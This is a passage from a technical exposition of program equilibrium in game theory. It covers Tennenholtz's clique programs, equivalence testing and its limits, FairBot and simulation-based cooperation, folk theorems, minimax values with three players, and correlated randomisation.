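| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Row's best response is a if Column plays a, and c if Column plays b. But Column can use a machine that predicts Row's action and plays b if Row plays a, and a if Row plays c, so neither action is a best response. If Row's machine runs forever, so does the calculation in Column's machine, and both players end up with b. Row then gets 0, although c would have given her 2. Self-recognition lets Row's machine work out its opponent's response in the matching game, but here it also lets Column's machine keep Row from playing a best response.

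Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much from this result about the limits of real decision-makers. He thinks the more interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to compute and observe.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't raise this problem, because a machine that always defects always plays a best response. If rationality means choosing the best response to the opponent's *action*, Binmore is right about cooperation.

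But Rubinstein also considers a game in which the players choose machines, as in Tennenholtz's program game. In Rubinstein's game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose self-recognizing machines that cooperate with each other.

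## The equality test that makes cooperation an equilibrium

In an example from Tennenholtz, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each likes it best if only the other does so, but both prefer that both open their space rather than neither. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and he has both of them submit this program:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
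STOP;
```

`DO(1,0)` means "cooperate with probability 1", and `DO(0,1)` means "defect with probability 1". This is the clique program in Tennenholtz's notation. His Theorem 1 is that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, and the proof takes a few lines.

If both players submit this program, the two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Column submits any other text instead, the texts differ, so Row's program defects. If Column's new program cooperates with probability q, he gets 0 · q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 − q, which is at most 1. Switching therefore lowers his payoff by at least 2. The same holds for Row.

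This proof doesn't depend on the lone defector's payoff of 5. The two clique programs would still be in equilibrium if that payoff were a million, because no program can defect against a clique program while it cooperates. In the repeated game, by contrast, a larger payoff for defecting means players must be more patient to sustain cooperation.

### Why a defector cannot pass the test

To collect the 5, Column would need a program that passes Row's test and still defects. But only one text passes, and that program cooperates when the two texts are identical. The test for an even number of characters failed because many programs pass it, including some that defect.

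In Tennenholtz's general language, two players who submit the same text can still act differently, because the keyword MY INDEX gives a program the index of the player who submitted it. Column could write a program that, when the texts match, cooperates for player 1 and defects for player 2. This doesn't help him, because his text would then differ from Row's.

Row can't get the same result by submitting a program that always cooperates. The table shows what happens when the players choose among three programs, with Row's payoff first:

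| | Column: clique | Column: always C | Column: always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: clique** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: always C** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: always D** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two programs that always cooperate are not in equilibrium, because either player could get a payoff of 5 by switching to "always D" or to the clique program, which also defects against a program that always cooperates.

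Against these three opponents, the clique program never earns less than "always D". There are other opponents against which it does. A program could defect against the clique program's text and cooperate with every other text, and "always D" would then get 5 where the clique program gets 1. But the clique program never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such programs *unexploitable*. (The paper by LaVictoire and colleagues is another version of this one, with the authors in a different order.)

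### Programs that differ only in wording

Suppose Row submits Tennenholtz's program, and Column submits this one:

```
IF P2 = P1 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

The two programs choose the same action whenever they are given the same two texts as input. But their own texts differ in two characters, so when they play each other, P1 and P2 are different and both programs defect. Each player gets 1. If both had used Row's version, or both had used Column's, each would have got 3.

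An extra space has the same effect, as J. V. Howard already noted, and so does renaming a variable or translating the program into another programming language. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that any change to the text of a player's program lowers that player's payoff as long as the other player keeps the clique program, even if the change doesn't affect what the program does.

A stray space can do even more damage in the two-line program from the previous section, which reconstructs its own text from a stored part. Suppose Column adds a space at the end of the second line but forgets to add it to the stored copy. His program then reconstructs the text without the space. If Row submits the original, Column's program finds a match and cooperates, while Row's program finds a mismatch and defects, so Column gets 0. The keyword MY PROGRAM prevents this mistake because the computer supplies the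 program's actual text.

Players who have never been in contact are unlikely to word their clique programs identically. With k equally popular wordings, two randomly matched players choose the same one with probability 1/k, so they average 1 + 2/k each. With ten wordings, this is 1.2, hardly better than defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

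### Agreeing on one text or several

If the players can talk beforehand, they can agree on a text. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed text does best by submitting it too. The need for identical wording is therefore no obstacle for two companies that negotiate before they deploy their programs, but it is for programmers who never meet.

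A program could instead accept a list of texts, but its author then has to make sure that every program on the list cooperates in return. Suppose Row and Column have different programs, each of which accepts only itself. If Row rewrites hers to accept Column's as well, Column's program still defects, because Row's new text isn't its own, and Row gets 0. If Column then adds Row's new text to his program, his own text changes and is no longer on Row's list. The players can avoid this by writing both programs together, using the method for texts that refer to one another, but this takes as much contact as agreeing on one text.

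A general rule can replace the list. For instance, both programs could delete all spaces and rename all variables in order of appearance before they compare texts. This handles trivial differences, provided that no defecting program passes as a copy. Ignoring spaces would be unsafe in Python, where indentation is part of the instructions and two programs that differ only in their spaces may act differently. Barasz and colleagues object to lists and rules of this kind because programmers must do all the reasoning in advance about which programs to trust.

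### Testing whether two programs do the same thing

It seems better to cooperate with any program that *behaves* the same way. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) considers this option and points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

To see why, suppose some program could always tell whether another program acts exactly like a given clique program. Take any computation M and write a program P that runs M for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. P cooperates if M has finished by then, and otherwise does what the clique program would do. If M never finishes, P acts like the clique program against every opponent. If M does finish, P cooperates with all sufficiently long texts, which the clique program doesn't do. The test would therefore determine whether M ever finishes, and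 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M.

In the 2009 draft of their paper, Peters and Szentes present this limit as a reason to prefer their contracts to programs. They consider the following contract, where c* is some given contract:

"Cooperate if the other contract is equivalent to c*. Otherwise defect."

They call it "obviously definable" and explain that it prescribes cooperation whenever the other contract represents the same function as c*, even if the wording differs.

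A contract is *definable* if some formula of arithmetic is true of a code and an action exactly when the contract answers that code with that action. The answer need not be computable, so Turing's result doesn't rule the contract out. But a theorem Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s does. It states that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would yield a sentence that is true exactly when the formula is false of its code, which is a contradiction.

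Suppose the equivalence-testing contract existed. For any sentence s of arithmetic, we could write another contract:

"If s is the case, act as c* does. Otherwise do the opposite of what c* does."

Here s stands for the sentence written out in full. This contract represents the same function as c* exactly when s is true, and we can compute the contract's code from the code of s. So s would be true exactly when the equivalence-testing contract cooperates with this one. This would give a formula for arithmetic truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The claim in the draft is therefore false if the test is supposed to work for all contracts.

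We can also write down a contract that defeats the test directly:

"If the equivalence-testing contract cooperates with this one, do the opposite of what c* does. Otherwise act as c* does."

The condition depends only on the equivalence-testing contract, not on which contract the other player signs. If the equivalence-testing contract cooperates with this contract, then this contract always does the opposite of c*, so the test should have led to defection. If the equivalence-testing contract defects, then this contract always acts as c* does, so the test should have led to cooperation.

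Weaker tests are definable. A contract can cooperate if there is a *proof*, from stated axioms, that the other contract is equivalent to c*, because proofs are finite texts and have codes. Versions of c* with a renamed variable or a reversed equation would pass this test, but some equivalent contracts would not. A contract could also apply the full test only to contracts whose formulas are below some level of logical complexity. The testing contract must then lie above that level, or someone could write the defeating contract below it. So it can't test for a reworded version of itself, which is what two cooperating players would need. Nigel Howard's metagames have a similar difficulty, because a rule could respond only to choices from the level below.

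None of this affects the folk theorem that Peters and Szentes prove. Their equilibrium contracts compare codes, and the draft notes that ordinary programs could make the comparison. The abstract of the 2012 *Econometrica* version describes contracts as definable functions of the other contracts' codes and does not mention a test for equivalence (Peters and Szentes).

### Reasoning about the other program's action

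Row needs to know whether Column's program will cooperate with hers, not whether the two programs are equivalent. Several later proposals test for cooperation instead of equivalence.

Van der Hoek and colleagues use *model checking*, a method for verifying that a system with finitely many states has a stated property. Their programs are small decision trees with a condition on each branch, and the conditions may refer to what any player does, now or at another time. An outcome is *coherent* if every action in it satisfies its condition. If both programs contain the condition "cooperate if the other cooperates", mutual cooperation is coherent. It is still coherent if one player instead writes "defect if the other does not cooperate".

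This solves the wording problem but brings back the trouble with promises that depend on actions. Mutual defection is also coherent for the same two programs. If one player cooperates only when both cooperate, and the other defects only when both defect, three of the four outcomes are coherent. A program that cooperates exactly when it defects has no coherent outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues reply that a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because several equilibria leave open what the players will choose. When several outcomes are coherent, the payoffs are still open after the players have chosen their programs, so we can't tell whether a player gains by switching. Barasz and colleagues likewise object that the approach doesn't amount to an algorithm.

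Their own program, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what can be proved about the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, they also prove S.

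Let A be the sentence "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's" and B the sentence "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's". The two programs may have different wordings. By their design:

- If B is provable, Row's program cooperates, so A is true.
- If A is provable, Column's program cooperates, so B is true.

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B". Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

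As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it, and two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player can reword FairBot without losing anything, and the two programs can even use different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with "always C", although defecting would give it a payoff of 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and correct it with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against "always D". This second proof may use an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it would be impossible to prove even that FairBot defects against "always D", because that requires proving that there is no proof that "always D" cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot,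 and defects against "always C".

A practical version of FairBot would search all proofs up to some maximum length, which is very slow. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

### Running the other program

A program can run the opponent's program and copy its action instead of proving what the opponent will do. If both programs do this, the simulations never end. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after nine simulations on average if ε is 0.1. The innermost program cooperates and each of the others copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the repeated-game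 strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

An opponent who always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average if ε is 0.1. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability x, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

With the payoffs used here and ε at most 1/3, the opponent's expected payoff is highest at x = 1, so two such programs are in equilibrium. If ε were 0.4, an opponent could get slightly more than 3 by defecting one time in six.

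In his later note, Oesterheld asks whether different robust programs are compatible with one another. Löb's theorem also applies when FairBot plays against the simulating program. The simulating program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will, so both cooperate.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that with ε = 0.1, the process would stop at most one time in nine. In their own design, a program first draws a random number that limits how deep its simulations can go, then adjusts the random numbers it passes to the simulated programs so that their limits are lower.

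Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where all programs can read the same random numbers. Their programs can then support any payoffs that a correlated strategy can produce, provided that every player gets more than their minimax value. If each program has only its own random numbers, the theorem holds for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, and only for payoffs that independent mixing can produce. For other games, they prove that simulation can't support everything that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

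Their counterexample has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. With text comparison, cooperation is an equilibrium because if one pirate submits a different text, the other two programs hire lawyers and the deviator gets 9 instead of 10.

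With simulation, a pirate can write a program that defects only when its simulations go deep. The others detect this only if their own simulations go deeper, and each program draws its depth independently. Suppose pirate 1 defects at depth t or more, where t is the greatest depth that she reaches at least three quarters of the time. If the others punish her by defecting, she still averages at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5, so this doesn't deter her. They must hire lawyers instead, which works only if both do. She gains 4 when they miss her defection and loses 1 when they hire lawyers, so to deter her, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 or more, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

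## The folk theorem: punishing whoever submits a different program

In the pirates' game, programs that compare texts can keep all three pirates cooperating. The simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues can also do this if they share random numbers, but not if each has only its own, because they then sometimes miss a deviation. Tennenholtz's general theorem relies on the fact that comparing texts catches every deviation, and on a list, fixed in advance, of what each player should do about each possible deviator.

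Take any base game with n players and finitely many actions. The players agree on strategies s₁, ..., sₙ, each of them an action or a mixed strategy, and they randomise separately. Player i's minimax value is

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of [max over a of uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)],

where a ranges over player i's actions and s₋ᵢ over the combinations of mixed strategies that the other players could use. According to Tennenholtz's Theorem 2, if the agreed strategies give every player i at least vᵢ, then there is a program equilibrium in which the players use them. He concludes that the program equilibrium payoffs coincide with the feasible and individually rational payoffs. "Feasible" refers to independent mixing here, so he claims nothing about payoffs that need a shared coin.

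The word "coincide" also implies that every program equilibrium gives each player i a payoff of at least vᵢ, but the printed proof contains no argument for this. Whether it is true depends on the number of players and on what information their programs can get about one another.

### The program, line by line

All n players submit the same text. For three players, with Tennenholtz's nested conditions merged to save space, it looks like this:

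```
X(1,2) := ...;  X(1,3) := ...;
X(2,1) := ...;  X(2,3) := ...;
X(3,1) := ...;  X(3,2) := ...;
X(1,1) := ...;  X(2,2) := ...;  X(3,3) := ...;
IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 AND P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(1, MY INDEX));
IF MY INDEX ≠ 2 AND P2 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(2, MY INDEX));
IF MY INDEX ≠ 3 AND P3 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(3, MY INDEX));
DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX));
```

Each row of dots stands for a list of probabilities, one for each action. `DO` carries out the strategy in brackets and ends the program.

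The first three lines are the table of punishments. X(1,2) is what player 2 does if player 1 has submitted a different text, X(1,3) is what player 3 does in that case, and so on. The entries in each line together form one combination of strategies that holds the deviator to the minimax value. The program's author solves the minimax problem beforehand and writes the resulting probabilities into the file.

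Different deviators may need different punishments. In the pirates' game, as Cooper and colleagues define it, at most two defectors can collect 14 gold pieces each, and lower-numbered pirates come first. If pirates 1 and 2 both defect, pirate 3 gets nothing whatever he does, so X(3,1) and X(3,2) can both be "defect". Defecting would not punish pirate 1, who would also defect and collect 14. The table should contain lawyers against her instead, because they hold her to 9.

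The fourth line contains the agreed strategies, with X(i,i) for player i. In the pirates' game, all three are "cooperate".

The next three lines check the other players' texts. For example, player 2's copy compares player 1's text with its own. If they differ, it carries out X(1,2) and stops. Otherwise it goes on to player 3's text. The condition on MY INDEX only skips the player's own text, which would always match. If every check succeeds, the program carries out the agreed strategy in the last line.

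If two players deviate at once, the others punish the one with the lower number. Under Peters and Szentes's contracts, players instead punish only a lone deviator, and take the agreed action if two or more contracts are wrong. Either rule works for a Nash equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, but neither protects the players against two who deviate together.

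The program for mutual cooperation in the previous section didn't need MY INDEX, because both copies compare the same two files and so carry out the same command. For the same reason, that program could never make one player cooperate more often than the other. With MY INDEX, the computer gives player 1's copy the number 1 and player 2's copy the number 2, so they look up different entries in the same table. The two copies can then act differently while still checking that their texts are identical.

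### Why nobody gains by switching

Suppose everyone submits this program and the agreed strategies s give each player i at least vᵢ. All the texts match, so each player j plays sⱼ, and player i gets uᵢ(s).

Now let player i submit any other text. Each of the other players finds that player i's text differs and that the remaining texts match, so they carry out the punishments in line i of the table. Call these mⁱ. Player i's new program reads the other players' texts, which haven't changed, and outputs some mixed strategy t that chooses action a with probability t(a). Her payoff is then

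uᵢ(t, mⁱ) = Σₐ t(a) uᵢ(a, mⁱ) ≤ maxₐ uᵢ(a, mⁱ) = vᵢ ≤ uᵢ(s).

The first inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The equality after it holds because mⁱ minimises player i's best payoff, and the last inequality is individual rationality. So player i doesn't gain, and the programs are in equilibrium.

Player i's new program can read the exact punishment from the table, including its probabilities. This doesn't help her, because the definition of vᵢ already assumes that she makes the best possible reply to the punishment. But her program must not have access to the results of the punishers' coin flips. If it did, it would match the coin every time in the coin-matching game, and she would win 1 instead of averaging 0. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this by outputting probabilities, and the computer makes the draws afterwards.

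His `DO` command also binds the punisher to those probabilities. The contracts of Peters and Szentes only restrict a player to a set of actions, from which he later chooses freely. Suppose Column's only payoff is a small bonus for showing heads. If his contract allows both heads and tails, he will show heads rather than toss the coin, and Row will match him. Peters and Szentes therefore use a different minimax value when they let players randomise, counting only punishments that the punishers would be willing to carry out when they choose from their allowed actions.

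In the program game, a player's willingness to punish doesn't matter once both players have submitted their programs. In Aumann's repeated game between Rowena and Colin, the even split required Rowena to be patient and Colin to carry out a threat that hurt him. In the program game, they can reach the even split in one round. If Rowena submits a text other than the agreed one, Colin's program leaves them both with nothing, so she prefers the even split. This assumes that Colin can't withdraw his program at the last moment.

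The punishment uses very little information about the deviator, since each program checks only whether another program's text is the same as its own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that such limited information is enough for a folk theorem with two players. The players submit policies that can't read each other and receive only a number that measures how different they are. For every individually rational pair of strategies, some measure of difference makes the pair an equilibrium outcome, even if the number can only be 0 or 1. The proof uses a measure that is 0 when both players submit the agreed policies and 1 when either deviates.

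### An unequal bargain in the prisoner's dilemma

The theorem doesn't require the players to share the gains from cooperation equally. Suppose player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always cooperates. With the usual payoffs, they get

player 1: ½ · 3 + ½ · 5 = 4,
player 2: ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5.

Tennenholtz doesn't work through an example of his general program, but for this bargain it would be:

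```
X(1,2) := (0,1);  X(2,1) := (0,1);
X(1,1) := (1/2,1/2);  X(2,2) := (1,0);
IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 AND P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(1, MY INDEX));
IF MY INDEX ≠ 2 AND P2 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN DO(X(2, MY INDEX));
DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX));
```

The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting. Both punishments are to defect with certainty. If both players submit this text, player 1's copy cooperates or defects with equal probability, and player 2's copy cooperates.

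Player 2 gets the worse deal. If player 1's program tossed its coin whatever player 2 submitted, player 2 could defect and get ½ · 5 + ½ · 1 = 3, twice the 1.5 he gets now. But to defect he has to change his program's text, and player 1's program then defects for certain, which leaves him with at most 1. The clique program would give both players 3 if they both submitted it, but if only player 2 does, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Player 2 therefore keeps to the agreed program, which gets him at least 0.5 more than any other.

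If player 1 cooperates with probability p while player 2 always cooperates, she gets 5 − 2p and he gets 3p. He can get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so he accepts as long as 3p is at least 1, and the lowest p she can choose is 1/3. At p = 1/3 he gets exactly 1 and is indifferent, which is enough for a Nash equilibrium. At p = 0.3 he would get only 0.9, so he would submit the program that always defects instead.

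On a real computer, rounding can break the equilibrium in the extreme case. Tennenholtz points out that a machine stores probabilities only to a limited number of binary digits, although he leaves the details aside. With eight digits, the nearest number to 1/3 is 85/256, which gives player 2 about 0.996, so he would rather defect. Rounding up to 86/256 gives him about 1.008 and restores the equilibrium.

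*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* contains a lopsided bargain of the same kind. In its version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With a suitable measure of difference, it is an equilibrium for one player always to cooperate and the other to cooperate two thirds of the time, with payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. The paper calls this odd, since players who cooperate because they are similar would be expected to act alike. It is not odd in Tennenholtz's game, because the two identical programs can assign the players unequal roles.

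### Can an equilibrium pay less than the minimax value?

Peters and Szentes point out that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule out program equilibria in which some players get less than their minimax value. The usual argument for Nash equilibria is that a player who is getting too little can switch to a best response to what the others are doing. In the program game, this shows only that she gets at least the minimax value of the *program game*, because the others' actions may change when she switches. That value could be lower than her minimax value in the base game if the other programs can read her new program and then pick the punishment that lowers her payoff most.

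Repeated games don't have this problem. The other players' moves can't depend on her move in the same round, so she can make a best reply in every round. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) therefore states the repeated-game theorem in both directions. Every equilibrium payoff is individually rational, and every feasible, individually rational payoff made up of rational numbers comes from an equilibrium in computable strategies.

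Economists who study contracts have avoided the difficulty by letting players decline to commit. In the model of Peters and Szentes, a player can sign a contract that leaves all her actions open, see what the others' contracts commit them to, and then choose. Kalai and colleagues make commitment voluntary. Tennenholtz's game has no later stage in which to choose, so a player's program must already include any reply she wants to make.

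With two players, a program that ignores its input is enough to guarantee a player her minimax value. Suppose Row wins 2 if she and Column both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing if the coins differ. Column's harshest punishment is to show heads with probability 1/3. Row then expects 2 · 1/3 from heads and 1 · 2/3 from tails, so her minimax value is 2/3. Row can guarantee this amount by also showing heads with probability 1/3, because she then expects 2 · 1/3 if Column shows heads and 1 · 2/3 if he shows tails. Column's program can read these probabilities in the text of her program, but it still can't reduce her expected payoff below 2/3.

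By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two numbers are equal in every finite two-player game. The lowest payoff to which Column can hold Row by mixing equals the highest payoff Row can guarantee herself by mixing. A player who is getting less than her minimax value can therefore always gain by submitting the program that plays her safest mixture. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* uses this argument for its own folk theorem. The argument also works for Tennenholtz's programs, so "coincide" is correct for two players in any language that allows programs with a constant output.

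### Three players and a missing quarter

With more players, the safest mixture may guarantee less than the minimax value. Here is a game, made up for the purpose, in which it does. Players 1 and 2 each choose H or T, and player 3 chooses L or R. Players 1 and 2 get 0 whatever happens. Player 3's payoffs are:

| | Player 3 plays L | Player 3 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Both play H** | 0 | 1 |
| **Both play T** | 1 | 0 |
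| **One plays H, the other T** | 1 | 1 |

To hurt player 3, players 1 and 2 have to choose the same action without letting her predict which one. Suppose first that they randomise separately and play H with probabilities p and q. Then L gives player 3 an average of 1 − pq, and R gives her 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The punishers want both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large. But their product is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is never more than ¼ · ¼ = 1/16, so at least one of them is ¼ or less. Player 3 therefore has an action worth at least ¾. If each punisher tosses a fair coin, both of her actions are worth exactly ¾, so ¾ is her minimax value.

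Players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to a lower payoff if they both see a coin toss that she can't. They both play H on heads and T on tails, so they always match, and each of player 3's actions gives her an expected payoff of only ½. They can't push her below ½, because she can toss her own coin to choose between L and R, which gives her an expected payoff of ½ when they match and 1 when they don't.

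So a program that ignores its input guarantees player 3 only ½. In general, if we treat the other players as a single opponent, the minimax theorem implies that the most a player can guarantee with such a program is the value to which the others could hold her by *correlated* punishment. Program equilibria can't give her less than this. The correlated value may be lower than the ordinary minimax value, as it is here (½ rather than ¾), and the theorem's "coincide" depends on whether program equilibria can give payoffs between the two. Repeated games can have a similar gap. *limits of correlation* observes that players with imperfect recall may start with uncorrelated strategies and still become correlated as the game goes on, and that little is known about the minimax value for more than two such players.

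Suppose the players agree that players 1 and 2 will play H and player 3 will play L with probability 0.4. Player 3 then gets 0.6, which is inside the gap. Can this be a program equilibrium?

In Tennenholtz's own language it can't. He doesn't give the argument, but it follows from the grammar in his appendix. A condition in his language can only test whether two items are equal, and the only texts it can refer to are those the players have submitted. Programs can't search a text for a command or compare it with a stored passage. If player 3 submits a text that differs from both of the others, every comparison has the same result whichever such text she submits. The programs of players 1 and 2 therefore respond with the same pair of mixed strategies and draw from them separately.

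Player 3 can work out this response in advance, since it doesn't depend on the details of her text. She can submit a program that plays whichever of her two actions does better against it, adding semicolons if necessary to make the text new, and get at least ¾ instead of 0.6. The argument doesn't depend on this particular game or on the number of players, as long as each of the others submits one definite program. So in Tennenholtz's language, his Theorem 2 is true in both directions.

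### Punishments that fit the text

Now give players 1 and 2 a more powerful language and leave player 3 with Tennenholtz's. Their programs can take her text apart. It contains nothing but comparisons between texts they also have, so they can follow the branches, find the `DO` command that her program will reach, and read off the probability x of L. Their programs say:

"If player 3 has submitted the agreed text, play H. Otherwise find x, and play H if x is at least ½ and T if it is less."

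Both programs find the same x, so they always match, even without a shared coin. If x is at least ½, both play H and player 3 gets 1 − x. If x is less than ½, both play T and she gets x. Either way she gets at most ½, so any deviation now lowers her payoff by at least 0.1. The agreement that gives her 0.6 is therefore an equilibrium, although 0.6 is less than her minimax value. The second half of Theorem 2 thus fails for languages like these.

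It matters that player 3 can't do to the others what they do to her. If she had the same powerful language, and all programs had to halt on every input, she could write a program that reconstructs its own text by the method described earlier, runs the programs of players 1 and 2 on that text, and plays the best reply to their response. She could store their texts in her program because in an equilibrium she takes them as given. If they would both play H, she would play R and get 1. If they would toss coins, she would get ¾. She would never get less than ¾, because their responses are separate mixtures and she plays a best reply to them.

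Players 1 and 2 can't prevent this by analysing her text more thoroughly. To find x, their programs would have to work out what hers does, but hers begins by working out what theirs do, so they would never finish, which the rules forbid. Whatever they do instead, her program can compute their response. The punishers can tailor the punishment only if they can predict the deviator and she can't predict them. J. V. Howard's programs on fast computers had the same sort of advantage over those on slow ones.

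Peters and Szentes prove a result of this kind for their contracts and call it "very surprising". They had expected that players who can read a deviator's contract might tailor the punishment to it and push her below her minimax value. Their lemma shows that, for any action, the deviator can write a contract that commits her to it and draws the same fixed punishment from the others.

The idea of the proof is easy to see if we apply it to player 3 and leave out randomisation. Suppose the lemma were false. Then for every pair of actions that players 1 and 2 might respond with, there would be an action, L or R, that no contract of player 3's could ever play against that pair. Let her sign this contract:

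"Find the pair of actions the others play in response to this contract, then play the action that no contract can play against that pair."

The contract gets some response, and it then plays the action that no contract can play against that response, which is a contradiction. So there is a pair of actions that player 3 can face whether she plays L or R. She chooses the better of L and R, and in this game one of them always gives her a payoff of 1. That is also her minimax value when the punishers can't randomise, since she has a safe reply to every fixed pair of actions by players 1 and 2.

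In their 2009 draft, Peters and Szentes show that, for contracts without randomisation, players can support a combination of actions if and only if it gives everyone at least this stricter minimax value. In the published abstract, they describe the result as a folk theorem for games with complete information.

### Learning about the deviator by running her program

Cooper and colleagues restate Tennenholtz's theorem as an "if and only if" for programs that randomise independently, subject to restrictions on the available programs. Their programs run the other players' programs and can choose a punishment based on the deviator's behaviour in those runs. Choosing the punishment this way still doesn't get player 3 below ¾ in the three-player game.

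Suppose player 3 submits a program that plays L with probability x and ignores its input. Players 1 and 2 each run it once with fresh random numbers, and each plays H after seeing L and T after seeing R. They now play H with probability x each, independently of each other and of what player 3 does in the actual game. Her average payoff is

x(1 − x²) + (1 − x)(1 − (1 − x)²) = 3x(1 − x).

This is 0 if she always plays L or always plays R, so the punishment is severe against a predictable player. But if she tosses a coin, x is ½ and she still gets ¾, because the two punishers respond to different runs and fail to match half the time.

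More test runs would not help the punishers, because for any number of runs, a small change in x changes their probabilities only slightly. By a standard fixed-point argument, some x is therefore a best reply to the response it provokes, and a best reply to separate mixtures is worth at least ¾. This argument does not apply to the punishers who read x directly from the text, because their response jumped from H to T at x = ½.

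The punishment would be harsher than any of these if players 1 and 2 could respond to player 3's action itself, as in the model of Bastianello and Ismail. They would both play H against L and T against R, so she would always get 0. Programs can't do this, because the computer draws the actions only after all the programs have given their output.

A shared source of random numbers doesn't lower the floor either, if player 3's program can read it too. In the version of Cooper and colleagues' model where all programs receive the same random numbers, players 1 and 2 could use one as a common coin. But if it landed on heads, player 3's program would read that, predict that both of them will play H, and play R.

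## Randomisation and correlated outcomes

A random draw that every program can read can make cooperation much more profitable, though it doesn't make punishments harsher. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomising separately. In a footnote, he says he uses no "convex hull" of programs (no weighted averages of different combinations of programs) and leaves mixtures of programs for later study. This restriction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, where separate and shared randomisation reach the same payoffs. In other games, it rules out payoffs that are much better for the players.

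### A game in which someone has to give way

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the loss with a game they call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2, which is also their minimax value. If exactly one player relinquished, their payoffs would total 10 instead of 4, but the player who relinquished would get nothing.

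Suppose Row fights with probability p and Column with probability q, and they draw separately. Row then gets 2pq + 10p(1 − q) = 10p − 8pq, and Column gets 10q − 8pq. These are equal only if p = q, so the best equal payoff is the highest value of

10p − 8p².

This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 6¼ − 3⅛ = 3⅛. Tennenholtz's programs therefore can't give both players more than 3⅛. At these probabilities, both players fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14%, and each outcome wastes part of the 10.

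If a fair coin decides who relinquishes, each player gets 5 on average. With correlated strategies, the feasible and individually rational payoffs fill the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). The advantage over separate randomisation is even larger for unequal bargains. If Column gets only 2, Row can get 8 with a lottery but at most 4.5 if they randomise separately. She gets 4.5 by fighting three quarters of the time while Column fights half the time.

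In a single round, the players need both a shared coin and a way to bind the loser to its result. In Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, a device sends each player a private message, and the players then act as they like. In this game, a player told to relinquish would get 0 by obeying and at least 2 by fighting, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to fight. If the game were repeated, the players could take turns relinquishing and punish anyone who refused.

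### Commitment devices

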